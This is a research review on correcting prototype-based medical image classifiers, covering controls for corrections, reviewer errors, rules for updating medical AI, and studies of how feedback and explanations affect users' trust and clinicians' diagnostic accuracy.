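Accuracy on the skin photographs stayed at 88.4%, and none of the other five methods improved it. On small pictures of clothing with added squares that revealed the label, the best method raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, about the level of a network trained without the squares. Success on such simple images is therefore weak evidence that a method will improve a medical classifier. After one correction to the skin classifier, heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which may be another confound. This useful discovery depended on someone looking at the maps again.

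### Comparing the correction with a random one

Accuracy can rise after a correction for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's judgement. Retraining means the network trains for longer, and removing almost any prototype may reduce overfitting. If removing a random prototype improves accuracy as much as removing the rejected one, the reviewer's choice made no difference to accuracy.

Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar check by giving each method arbitrary masks. On handwritten digits with added squares, the method CDEP improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points with correct masks and by 17.8 with arbitrary ones. Nearly all the gain must have come from something other than the content of the feedback, which a test with only correct masks would not have shown. Another method, RBR, gained 20.2 points with correct masks but lost 22.1 with arbitrary ones, so it did respond to the feedback but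 was vulnerable to errors in it.

CDEP and RBR were also the two methods that failed when the researchers introduced feedback only after a network had learnt to use the squares, while the other four recovered. This test is closer to what a reviewer faces, since she usually starts with a trained classifier.

In Alavi's experiment with birds and watermarks, training with randomly chosen edits raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 76.3%, while selected edits raised it to 98.2%. Some random edits must have helped by chance, but most of the improvement depended on selecting the edits.

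The random change should resemble the real one as closely as possible. Alavi first compared background replacements with minor changes such as cropping, but the test then also flagged 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. When the placebos served as the comparison instead, these false alarms disappeared and the real confounds still stood out. For a prototype network, a fair comparison would remove random prototypes from the same class with a similar influence on the score, and retrain in the same way. Several random draws are better than one, because a single draw may pick another bad prototype.

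### Testing again after retraining

Retraining can bring a rejected confound back. The team should therefore keep test cases for every confound that reviewers have rejected and run them all after each retraining, even if the latest correction concerned something else.

Repeated use makes a test set less informative. If a team tries 20 corrections and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. The team can use one set for routine checks and keep a second untouched until it is ready to release a new version.

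### When reviewers are wrong or disagree

Most of these experiments used simulated feedback, but real reviewers overlook things. Friedrich and colleagues tested incomplete masks and concluded that they worked nearly as well as correct ones. That conclusion is fair for most methods on the digits, but less so on the pictures of clothing. There, the mask loss gained 24.2 points with incomplete masks and 31.1 with correct ones. Adding altered copies gained 3.4 points with incomplete masks and 29.4 with correct ones, because the copies made with incomplete masks still contained part of the square.

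Wrongly approving a change can be worse than leaving it out. Alavi simulated a reviewer who sometimes approved a training image in which the bird had changed to the other class but the label had not. When the correction covered only the background, a 5% rate of such errors cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the uncorrected network's. When the correction also covered the watermark, the network tolerated more errors. A spot check of the approved images would have caught this problem, since all 50 swapped images examined in the audit were bad.

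Research on outlining objects shows most clearly how far simulated reviewers differ from real ones. Sporring describes RClicks, a project that used 475,544 clicks from real people to model where people click when correcting an outline. Outlining programs needed roughly 5% to 29% more clicks to reach a target accuracy with this model than with the usual simulated clicks. The usual simulations therefore seem to underestimate the work, though RClicks measured clicks and not time. Most of the timed tests with real users in the review had one to ten participants, too few to show how much reviewers vary.

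Sporring warns against treating an uncorrected item as an accepted one. A reviewer may have approved it, missed an error or never looked at it. The same applies to prototypes, so a review tool should record "seen and approved" separately from "no response".

Disagreement needs similar care, because two careful reviewers can differ. One dermatologist may regard redness around a lesion as useful evidence, while another considers it a result of scratching. Statistical methods can estimate a consensus and each person's errors, but Sporring notes that they depend on assumptions and can't by themselves separate mistakes from legitimate differences of interpretation. A majority vote would hide this distinction. The team could instead apply each verdict to a separate copy of the classifier and compare the results for each group, although this won't settle what counts as a valid reason.

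Theory gives another reason not to rely on the quantity of feedback. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a learner that labels each new case and cites an earlier case as its reason, much as a prototype network does. If the label is wrong, a teacher supplies the right one and a feature that separates the two cases. For instance, if the learner calls a horse a zebra and cites an earlier zebra, the teacher replies that the new animal is a horse and has no stripes.

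Bar Oz and colleagues derive the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic algorithm can guarantee when the teacher is perfect. If the labels follow from R patterns, each a combination of at most M features, this limit is at most R × M. With four disease patterns of three features each, the best algorithm would therefore make at most 12 mistakes, however many patients arrive. In one problem they construct, feedback on features limits the learner to a single mistake, whereas correct labels alone guarantee no limit.

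This advantage is less secure when the teacher makes errors. Bar Oz and colleagues also prove a limit on the learner's mistakes when the teacher is imperfect, and show that no algorithm can improve on it in general. So no algorithm can guarantee for every such problem that the learner's excess mistakes per case will shrink towards zero as cases accumulate, although some do for particular problems. These are worst-case results about an abstract teacher, and real reviewers may do less harm. Still, a hospital can't assume that collecting more feedback will cancel out the errors in it.

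### Who may change a model in clinical use

Bontempelli and colleagues point out that a malicious annotator could corrupt a classifier, so they recommend restricting ProtoPDebug to trusted people. Honest reviewers also make mistakes, so a second person should approve each change, as with stored corrections. The law also limits who can release a change to a medical product.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers plan some changes to medical devices in advance. Its current guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer with such a plan can update the software after clearance or approval without a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still need one. According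 to Vecchione's report on the December 2024 version, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

The earlier claim that regulations prevent products in clinical use from being retrained on user feedback is therefore too broad for the United States. A manufacturer could propose a plan under which it sets the weights of a rejected prototype to zero, refits the final layer and releases the updated classifier only if it passes the acceptance test for every patient group. The FDA would have to agree that the plan is specific enough. Adding a concept that lets the classifier diagnose another disease would probably require a new submission.

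The European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows a similar principle. It requires high-risk systems to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn once they are on the market, changes that the provider planned and included in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. A dermatologist who finds a bad prototype should therefore report it to the manufacturer, even if the software would let her delete it.

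## What giving feedback does to users' trust

Studies conflict on how giving feedback affects users' trust. Most of them tested lay people on simple tasks, such as finding faces in photographs or sorting emails. A dermatologist who reports a bad prototype has a say in how the classifier works, which people tend to like, but she has also seen it make an obvious mistake and spent time correcting it.

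### A small amount of control

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it predicts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether a little control would change their minds. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 high school students to predict how the student had ranked on a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model could make the forecasts for them, but they knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

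Most participants chose in advance whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on their own. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. In the second study, 816 people did the same task online for a smaller bonus.

| Study | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32 |
| 1 | Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73 |
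| 1 | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76 |
| 2 | None | 47 |
| 2 | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71 |
| 2 | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71 |
| 2 | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68 |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could change its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could change them by up to ten. Those with the tightest limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. People who could make changes also had smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

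This is a large effect on reliance, but the evidence on trust is weaker. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in the model, and report no interesting differences between the groups in these two studies. Having some control apparently led many people to use the model without improving their opinion of it. But in a third study, people first made a round of forecasts and then learnt how well they had done. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

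The adjustments changed individual forecasts but not the model, so they resemble overwriting a concept value for one patient more than rejecting a prototype. A doctor can usually overrule a classifier's advice, so she already has the kind of control that made the difference here. These studies don't address whether also being able to change the model would add anything.

### Control combined with explanations

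In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) let people change the classifier itself. Their program, EluciDebug, sorted messages into "hockey" and "baseball" after training on ten examples. It showed 40 participants which words it used and how much each counted, and they could add words, remove them or change their importance. Another 37 participants used a version without explanations, in which they could only correct the labels. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

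The people who could see and edit the words scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. They also rated their version more helpful, at 4.8 out of 6 compared with 4.3, and the researchers found no difference in how much work the two groups felt they had done. These results are promising if trust depends partly on understanding a system and being able to steer it, as Teso and Kersting assume.

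However, the group with the word list also had a similar list in front of them during the test, so part of their higher score may reflect how easy such a list is to read rather than a better understanding of the classifier gained while using it. Their classifier also ended up more accurate, with an F1 of 0.85 compared with 0.77, which is enough to explain why they found it more helpful. The experiment gave people explanations and control together, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Kulesza and colleagues asked participants about understanding, workload and the program's features, not about trust.

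Teso and Kersting's questionnaire comes closer to the question, and it found that trust fell when the explanations stayed wrong. But that result is about the explanations people saw, and they might have responded the same way if someone else had made the corrections. To isolate the effect of correcting, an experiment has to show everyone the same system and let only some of them correct it.

### Correcting a face detector

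Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested how giving feedback affects users' trust. They expected feedback to raise trust if the system then improved, and to lower it if it did not. This matched older studies of human teams, in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their suggestions, and less if the leader asked for suggestions and ignored them.

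The 153 participants were crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each looked at 90 photographs in three rounds of 30, with boxes marking the faces that an AI system had supposedly found. The researchers had prepared all the boxes by hand, and in 18 photographs they had deliberately missed a face or put a box around something else.

One group corrected these mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group the system would learn from the corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The other group only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed the answers would go to the researchers. In both groups, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest, so everyone saw 18 mistakes in total, but at different times.

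Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the system was reliable, that it did as well as a highly competent person, and that it was easy to follow.

The group that corrected the boxes reported lower trust (F = 7.61, p < 0.01, η² = 0.049). The η² value means that the difference between the groups accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. With two groups of nearly equal size, this is a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. The group that made corrections also thought the system was less accurate (F = 6.99, η² = 0.035), although both groups had seen the same number of mistakes.

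Improvement in the system did not prevent the loss of trust, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Participants clearly noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, since the actual trend explained about 40% of the variation in their ratings of how it had changed. Yet the experiment found no effect of the trend on trust. People who corrected the system and then saw its error rate drop from 30% to 10% still seem to have lost as much trust as those who saw it get worse.

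This surprising result has several possible causes. The people who corrected boxes also did more work, waited between rounds and believed they were teaching the system, and any of these might have lowered their trust. Both groups had to judge every photograph, so the difference isn't simply that one group was looking for mistakes.

### The follow-up experiments

Six years later, the same team tried to separate these causes in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). The first of its three experiments uses the face detector again, and the other two use a program that decides whether a passage comes from a history or a computer science textbook. The systems were right 80% of the time in every round. None of them learnt from the feedback, although the researchers told many participants that the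 systems would.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of feedback on trust | Effect of feedback on perceived accuracy | Perceived accuracy from first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, faces | 107 crowd workers | Not significant | Not significant (F = 3.71) | Fell |
| 2, passages | 144 crowd workers | Not significant (F = 0.85) | Not significant (F = 0.95) | Rose |
| 3, passages | 94 students | Not significant (F = 1.51) | Not significant (F = 0.87) | Rose |

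In the first experiment, half the conditions let people correct the boxes and half let them only mark photographs as right or wrong. Within each half, some participants believed that the system was learning and others did not. Neither correcting boxes nor believing that the system was learning had a significant effect on trust. The paper reports a p-value of 0.050 for the effect of correcting on perceived accuracy and treats it as not significant, though the F value corresponds to about 0.057. These results do not support the abstract's claim that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively correct answer.

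People who corrected boxes rated how the system had changed over the session more negatively than the other group did (F = 3.95, η² = 0.037), but the groups differed only on this measure. The p-value is just below 0.05. The experiment tested two factors on three measures, and if these six tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

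This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because an experiment with 107 people would miss an effect on trust as large as the one in 2020 about one time in three. But it isn't independent confirmation either, since Honeycutt and colleagues reused the 2020 data for two of the four conditions, which makes the experiment an extension of the first study. The evidence that correcting a system lowers trust in it therefore comes mainly from the 2020 study.

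The experiment makes one explanation a little less likely, because people who believed the system was learning, and who had to wait between rounds, did not trust it significantly less than the others. But the test was weak, because the researchers had not fully convinced these people that the system was learning. Their average agreement that it used their feedback correctly was only 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7.

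In the two text experiments, the program listed the five words that contributed most to each decision. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the topic and rated the words, and a third also made a new list of the five most relevant words. To ensure there were errors to correct, the researchers had trained the program on only the first 70% of each textbook and altered it so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as signs of history.

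Neither experiment found any effect of feedback on trust. Each group had only about 48 people in the second experiment and 31 in the third, so both could have missed a small effect. The published figures for the third experiment also suggest that its trust test included ten people whom the researchers had excluded for inaccurate answers.

People in all the groups came to believe that the text program was getting more accurate, when it was not. This included people who gave no feedback and had no reason to think that the program would change. In the second experiment, everyone saw the passages in the same order, which could have caused the belief. The third experiment varied the order and still found it.

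### Weak and strong email classifiers

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) studied feedback and explanations separately, whereas Kulesza and colleagues had combined them. Participants imagined they were testing a program to sort their boss's emails into "hockey" and "baseball". Some saw the three words that had influenced each prediction most, and others saw only the prediction. Within each group, a third gave no feedback, a third corrected or confirmed the label, and a third named three words the program should use. The researchers ran the experiment first with a weak classifier and then with a strong one, with about 180 people each time.

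| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test emails | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Mistakes in the 20 emails shown | 5 | 2 |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Effect of feedback on trust | Raised it (F = 4.27, p = 0.015) | No clear effect alone (p = 0.078) |
| Effect of explanations on trust | Lowered it (F = 14.57, p < 0.001) | No clear effect alone (p = 0.159) |
| Effect of the combination | No additional effect (p = 0.863) | Depended on the pairing (F = 5.69, p = 0.004) |

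People who gave either kind of feedback on the weak classifier trusted it more than people who gave none. The opposite happened with the face detector. Explanations reduced trust considerably, probably because they showed how poor the classifier's reasons were. When participants chose their own words, about three quarters of those words were not among the classifier's top three.

With the strong classifier, people who had to name words as feedback without seeing the words the classifier used trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback if they can't see why the system needs it. They recommend offering explanations and feedback together.

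People in every condition, including those who had to name words without an explanation, wanted to be able to give feedback, rating its importance above 6 out of 7 on average. Wanting to give feedback does not mean that giving it will raise their trust.

### Why the results conflict

Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting mistakes makes them stand out more. In their 2020 experiment, participants could pass quickly over a photograph with the right boxes, but had to stop and act when a box was wrong. They may have remembered the mistakes better and so overestimated how many there were. This fits the lower estimates of accuracy, but the researchers didn't test memory. An easy check would be to ask participants afterwards which photographs contained a mistake, and see whether those who corrected the boxes remembered more.

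The email results provide some support for the salience explanation. People who named words for the weak classifier rated its accuracy lower than people who gave no feedback (F = 4.72, p = 0.010), but they trusted it more. People who think a system makes more mistakes don't necessarily trust it less, so salience alone can't account for all these results.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the conflict. In the face experiments, people rated the system they had just seen, for example on whether it "performs reliably". In the email experiments, participants said whether they would trust the classifier to sort their boss's emails, and those who had given feedback knew that the classifier was supposed to learn from it first. With the weak classifier, 76% of the people who had named words expected it to do better on new emails, compared with 59% of those who had corrected labels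 and 47% of those who had given no feedback. Correcting a system could therefore lower people's opinion of the version they corrected while raising their hopes for the next one. No experiment has tested this directly, but it would reconcile the two sets of results and explain why feedback helped less with the strong classifier, which had less room to improve.

Effort is another possible cause. Drawing boxes takes longer than marking a photograph as wrong, and people may resent the extra work. The result for the strong email classifier fits this explanation, because people had to name three words for every email even though 18 of the 20 predictions were right. The EluciDebug result fits less well, since its users felt no more burdened than people who only corrected labels. However, they could choose which corrections to make, whereas the face and email experiments required a response to every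 item. Most people who use a classifier at work would give feedback only when they wanted to, and Honeycutt and colleagues list this difference among the limits of their experiments.

In 2026, researchers studying how giving feedback affects trust favoured the explanation that the effect depends on whether the task has an objective answer. Drawing a box around a face corrects an obvious error, because a box either contains a face or it doesn't. Choosing the five words that best indicate a passage is about history is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels more like teaching the system to think as you do. The researchers point out that studies with favourable results mostly used systems that people adjusted to their own preferences. In one study, people who could change the settings of a program that recommended academic papers found the same recommendations more relevant.

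This is plausible, but the experiments give it little support. The first found no significant loss of trust, so it isn't clear that feedback affected trust differently in the face and text tasks. The tasks also differed in ways other than subjectivity. The text program gave reasons for its decisions, whereas a box around a face is the decision itself. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary only how subjective the feedback is.

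Smith-Renner and colleagues' results also count against this explanation. Whether an email is about hockey or baseball has a right answer, and their participants chose that answer 91% of the time and were unsure in nearly all other cases. Correcting these labels is therefore as objective as correcting a box. If the explanation were right, correcting them should have lowered trust, but it raised trust when the classifier was weak.

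How a system responds to feedback may matter more than whether the feedback is objective. Renner (2020), in *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, compared three versions of a program that groups documents by topic and lets people refine the groups. The versions differed in how quickly they updated, how closely they followed the user's instructions, and how much else changed. People disliked slow updates most, followed by updates that ignored their instructions. Some people disliked unexpected changes, but others found the new information interesting. The face, email and passage experiments could not measure any of this, because their systems never used the feedback during the session.

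### What to expect with prototypes

None of the experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues or by Smith-Renner and colleagues involved prototypes. Proto-RSet's user study did, but it compared methods by computing time and accuracy. Any prediction about how prototype feedback affects trust is therefore inferred from other tasks.

Rejecting an obvious confound is probably similar to correcting a box. Bontempelli and colleagues' lay reviewers nearly always agreed on which patches showed only background, and a prototype for a hospital stamp or a coloured sticker is just as obviously a mistake. If correcting such mistakes lowers trust, reviewers who spend an afternoon rejecting them should end up with a lower opinion of the classifier.

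Other feedback depends more on judgement. Dermatologists can disagree about redness around a lesion, just as readers can disagree about the best words for a history passage. A reviewer who requires a prototype, renames it or chooses between two reasonable ones can bring the classifier closer to her way of thinking. If having an objective answer matters as much as Honeycutt and colleagues suggest, these corrections should harm trust less than rejections do, and might raise it.

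Prototype review also differs from both tasks because one verdict can affect every image in which the prototype appears. Rejecting one sticker prototype may remove the cause of hundreds of errors, which a reviewer may find more satisfying than correcting 18 boxes one by one. But she may have to look through dozens of harmless prototypes to find the harmful one. A tool that shows the most suspicious prototypes first would save her time, but if nearly all the prototypes she sees are bad, she may conclude that nearly everything in the classifier is bad. The tool should therefore show her what share of the prototypes she has reviewed and how many of the others look sound.

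The two groups in the face experiments saw equally accurate systems, so differences in quality can't explain any difference in their trust. But a dermatologist who finds that a classifier has learnt a sticker as a prototype has a good reason to trust it less. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants responded sensibly in this respect, since most of those who saw the weak classifier's reasons thought it wasn't good enough, and most of those who saw the strong classifier's reasons thought it was.

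Trust can also rise too far after feedback. Nearly half the people who gave the weak email classifier no feedback expected it to improve anyway, and the readers of textbook passages saw progress where there was none. A reviewer who has clicked "reject" may assume that the problem is solved, although another prototype may now rely on the confound or retraining may have brought it back. The tool should therefore show her the results of the acceptance test, including any patient groups for whom accuracy fell. It should do so quickly, since Renner's findings suggest that people would tolerate Proto-RSet's updates, which take seconds, much better than a 90-minute retraining.

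Even if giving feedback clearly changed reviewers' trust, a hospital could infer little from that about most of its staff. Two or three specialists might review a classifier that hundreds of doctors then use. Those doctors would know at most that colleagues had checked it, which is different from correcting it themselves. The experiments described here measured only the trust of people who dealt with the system directly.

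A direct test would need three groups of reviewers. The first would only look at the prototypes, the second would judge them without changing the classifier, and the third would judge them and see the corrected version. Comparing the first two groups would show how judging the prototypes affects trust, and comparing the last two would show what seeing a correction adds. The researchers would have to tell the second group that its verdicts would have no effect, or they would also be measuring disappointment at being ignored. Each group should include some people with a sound classifier and some with a confounded one, so that the researchers can tell whether a change in trust is justified. Participants should answer separate questions about the version they reviewed and the version they expect to use.

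## Whether clinicians decide better

Clinicians' trust in a classifier affects patients only through how they act on its advice, so the most useful measures are how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. A questionnaire can't measure either rate. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work on clinicians who express scepticism about AI advice but rely on it anyway.

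Suppose the dermatologist has to decide whether each lesion is malignant, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. She follows right advice in 90% of cases and wrong advice in 60%. With only two possible answers, she is correct whenever she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80

A warier colleague follows right advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. He is slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, because the gap between his two rates is 35 percentage points and hers is 30. But he makes the correct decision in only 72% of cases, because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice and he rejects a quarter of the right advice.

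Her 80% isn't impressive either, since she would have scored the same by following every piece of advice. To beat this classifier, a doctor has to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right advice. She rejects 40% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right, which is exactly four times the rate. Her colleague rejects 60% of the wrong advice and 25% of the right, which is only 2.4 times the rate.

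Wariness helps when the advice is poor. If the classifier is right on only 40% of the photographs that contain a coloured patch, she gets 60% of those right and he gets 66%. Given their habits, he does better than she does whenever the advice is right less than about 57% of the time. A hospital should therefore measure both rates for each group of patients. It should also count the two kinds of mistake separately, because following a wrong "benign" may leave a melanoma untreated, while following a wrong "malignant" usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

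Overall accuracy doesn't show whether doctors follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, scored participants by the share of ten images they diagnosed correctly. An explanation could make doctors follow more correct advice and more incorrect advice and leave that score unchanged.

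### Five reader studies

In a reader study, clinicians diagnose stored cases with different kinds of help. The table lists five reader studies that used prototypes or concepts. These studies tested how seeing an explanation affects clinicians, but the clinicians had no way to correct the model.

| Task and year | Readers | Comparison | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings, 2024 | 8 non-specialists | Advice with prototypes, against no help | 47% to 71% |
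| Melanoma, 2024 | 116 clinicians | Advice with concepts, against advice alone | 72.3% to 73.2%, not significant |
| Melanoma, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | Advice with concepts, against advice alone | 79.9% to 82.7% |
| Lung nodules, 2024 | 6 radiologists | Advice with concepts, with or without prototypes, against advice alone | Up when the advice was right, down when it was wrong |
| Chest X-rays, 2024 | 220 physicians | Prototypes, against explanations of local features | Higher with local features |

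The study with the largest gain provides the least evidence about explanations, because readers in its comparison condition had no AI help.

### Prototypes for brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and intensive care staff use it to catch seizures and similar patterns that can cause lasting damage. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype network that sorts EEG recordings into six categories. Each prototype is a whole 50-second recording that at least 20 experts had labelled. Some prototypes represent a pattern halfway between two categories, such as one that is turning into a seizure.

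The users were a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, and had help only one of those times. A randomly chosen half of the users had help the first time. The screen showed the new recording, a similar prototype, and a bar chart of the network's probability for each category.

All eight participants improved with help, and their mean accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. They took 32 seconds per recording instead of 25, which adds about 12 minutes over 100 recordings. For someone covering a ward at night without a specialist, the gain in accuracy would justify the extra time.

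But the bar chart might account for the whole gain. No participant saw the chart without the prototypes, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. Agreement between pairs of users also rose, from 47% to 62%, as would be expected if they were all following the same advice. A Duke University news release, carried by Medical Xpress (2024), reports that these users did better than users of a similar black-box model in an earlier study. That comparison is weak, because the two studies may have differed in many ways besides the explanations.

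The recordings were also easier than usual. Barnett and colleagues chose ones that experts largely agreed on, and included equal numbers of each category. Across the full collection, two experts gave the same label only 52% of the time. Five of the 13 people invited did not finish both stages.

### Concepts for melanoma

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier's advice with and without explanations. The classifier looks for signs that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanations name the signs and outline them on the photograph.

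The clinicians first diagnosed photographs unaided, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 66.2% unaided and 72.3% with the diagnosis alone. It was 73.2% with the explanation added, a difference from the diagnosis alone that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Of the 116 clinicians, 52 did better with the explanation, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

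This study also reports how often clinicians followed wrong advice, but not how often they followed right advice. That second rate can be estimated from the published averages. In a yes-or-no task, clinicians' accuracy and their overall agreement with the advice differ only in how they count the cases where the advice was wrong. The averages therefore imply that the classifier was right about 82% of the time, close to the 81% it scored on its test images. The rate for right advice then follows by subtraction.

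| | Advice alone (%) | With explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice (estimate) | 80 | 82 |
| Followed wrong advice | 63.0 | 67.9 |
| Followed advice overall | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3 | 73.2 |

Clinicians followed both correct and wrong advice more often once they saw the explanation. The overall rise was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the rise for wrong advice was not (p = 0.126). If these figures are about right, the explanation made clinicians more likely to follow advice but no better at spotting errors.

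The same estimate suggests that clinicians would have scored about 82% if they had always followed the advice, nine points more than they did. This means their overrides lost more correct answers than they gained. The result doesn't justify always following the advice, because the test images resembled those the classifier had learnt from, and a doctor who never overrides it can't catch a confound at a new hospital.

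A dermatologist could easily correct a classifier like this in a single case. If it has found exactly two signs of melanoma and she thinks one of them is a reflection, switching that sign off changes the diagnosis. The study didn't offer this option. It is also unclear whose corrections the classifier should use. When clinicians picked their own reasons from the list, the overlap between two clinicians on the same lesion averaged 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.27 between clinician and classifier. A dermatologist who corrected the classifier's concepts would often be overruling a reading that some of her colleagues share.

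### What the trust ratings measured

For every photograph, the same clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the classifier. Chanda and colleagues report that the explanation raised confidence by 12% and trust by 18%, both statistically significant increases.

The increases are smaller than the reported percentages suggest. When the paper's ratings for confident and uncertain predictions are averaged, mean trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 and mean confidence from 7.5 to 7.8, roughly 3.5% each. The larger percentages seem to come from averaging the percentage change for each photograph. This favours increases because a change from 4 to 8 counts as a 100% rise, while a change from 8 to 4 counts as only a 50% fall.

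Even a small rise is worth a warning if accuracy doesn't rise with it, and the ratings had little to do with how reliable the classifier was on a given photograph. In the last phase, the screen also showed whether the classifier was confident in its prediction, but this barely changed clinicians' ratings. Their mean trust rating was 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Their mean confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly lower when the classifier was uncertain (7.69) than when it was confident (7.82), but a gap about half that size had existed before they could see the classifier's confidence.

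Agreement mattered much more, with mean trust at 7.55 when the clinician and the classifier gave the same diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. These clinicians seem to have trusted the classifier partly because it confirmed what they already thought. Where the diagnoses matched, trust was also very slightly higher if the classifier's reasons resembled the clinician's own (correlation 0.087).

A prototype's past record might be a more useful signal than a confidence score. If the prototype that most influenced a diagnosis had also most influenced 40 earlier ones, the screen could show how many of those were correct. The software can compute this count, and the doctor would not have to interpret a probability. The display would need testing, because a doctor could ignore the count as easily as she ignores a confidence score.

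### A second attempt with better results

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved version of the classifier on 76 dermatologists while tracking their eyes. Each diagnosed 16 photographs, half of them melanomas, first with only the classifier's diagnosis and then again with its explanation as well. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

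This is the best evidence in the table that a concept explanation helps beyond the advice itself, but the effect is modest. With eight photographs of each kind, one more correct answer is worth 6.25 points, so the average dermatologist gained less than half a correct answer. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The order of the phases is a bigger problem than the size of the effect. Everyone saw the photographs with advice alone first, so the second score includes whatever dermatologists gain from a second look. The paper cites radiology research to argue that physicians remember few of the medical images they have seen, but the dermatologists may still have become quicker at the task or more used to the screen. A group that saw the plain advice twice would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

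The paper suggests several reasons why this study found an effect when the earlier one did not. The classifier was more accurate, at 86.5% on its main test set. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, whereas the earlier participants also rated their confidence and trust. The screen showed only the classifier's highest-confidence explanation, instead of everything it had detected. Someone designing a display of prototypes could easily copy this last change by showing one strong match instead of ten.

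Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the classifier than when they agreed, 22.7 compared with 16.7 in the phase with explanations. Disagreement made them look harder, but it apparently didn't help them catch errors, since the study found no significant difference between the phases on photographs where the classifier was wrong. However, each dermatologist would have seen only about two such photographs, too few to learn much from.

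### Explanations that persuade

A small study of lung nodules suggests that explanations can do harm when the classifier's advice is wrong, which is when they could be most valuable. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports on six radiologists who judged whether nodules were malignant. They saw the classifier's prediction alone, with scores for named concepts, or with both the scores and a prototype for each concept.

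According to a later paper on the same classifier, *Proto-Caps*, explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the prediction was right, but tended to make them more likely to give a wrong diagnosis when it was wrong. Six people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but its direction matches that in the melanoma study of 2024.

The radiologists liked the explanations and described them as a second opinion that could confirm their view or prompt them to think again. One said that the prototypes drew attention back to parts of the finding they might have missed. An explanation that draws attention to real signs of malignancy will help if the nodule is malignant, but it will also make a benign nodule with some of the same signs look more suspicious.

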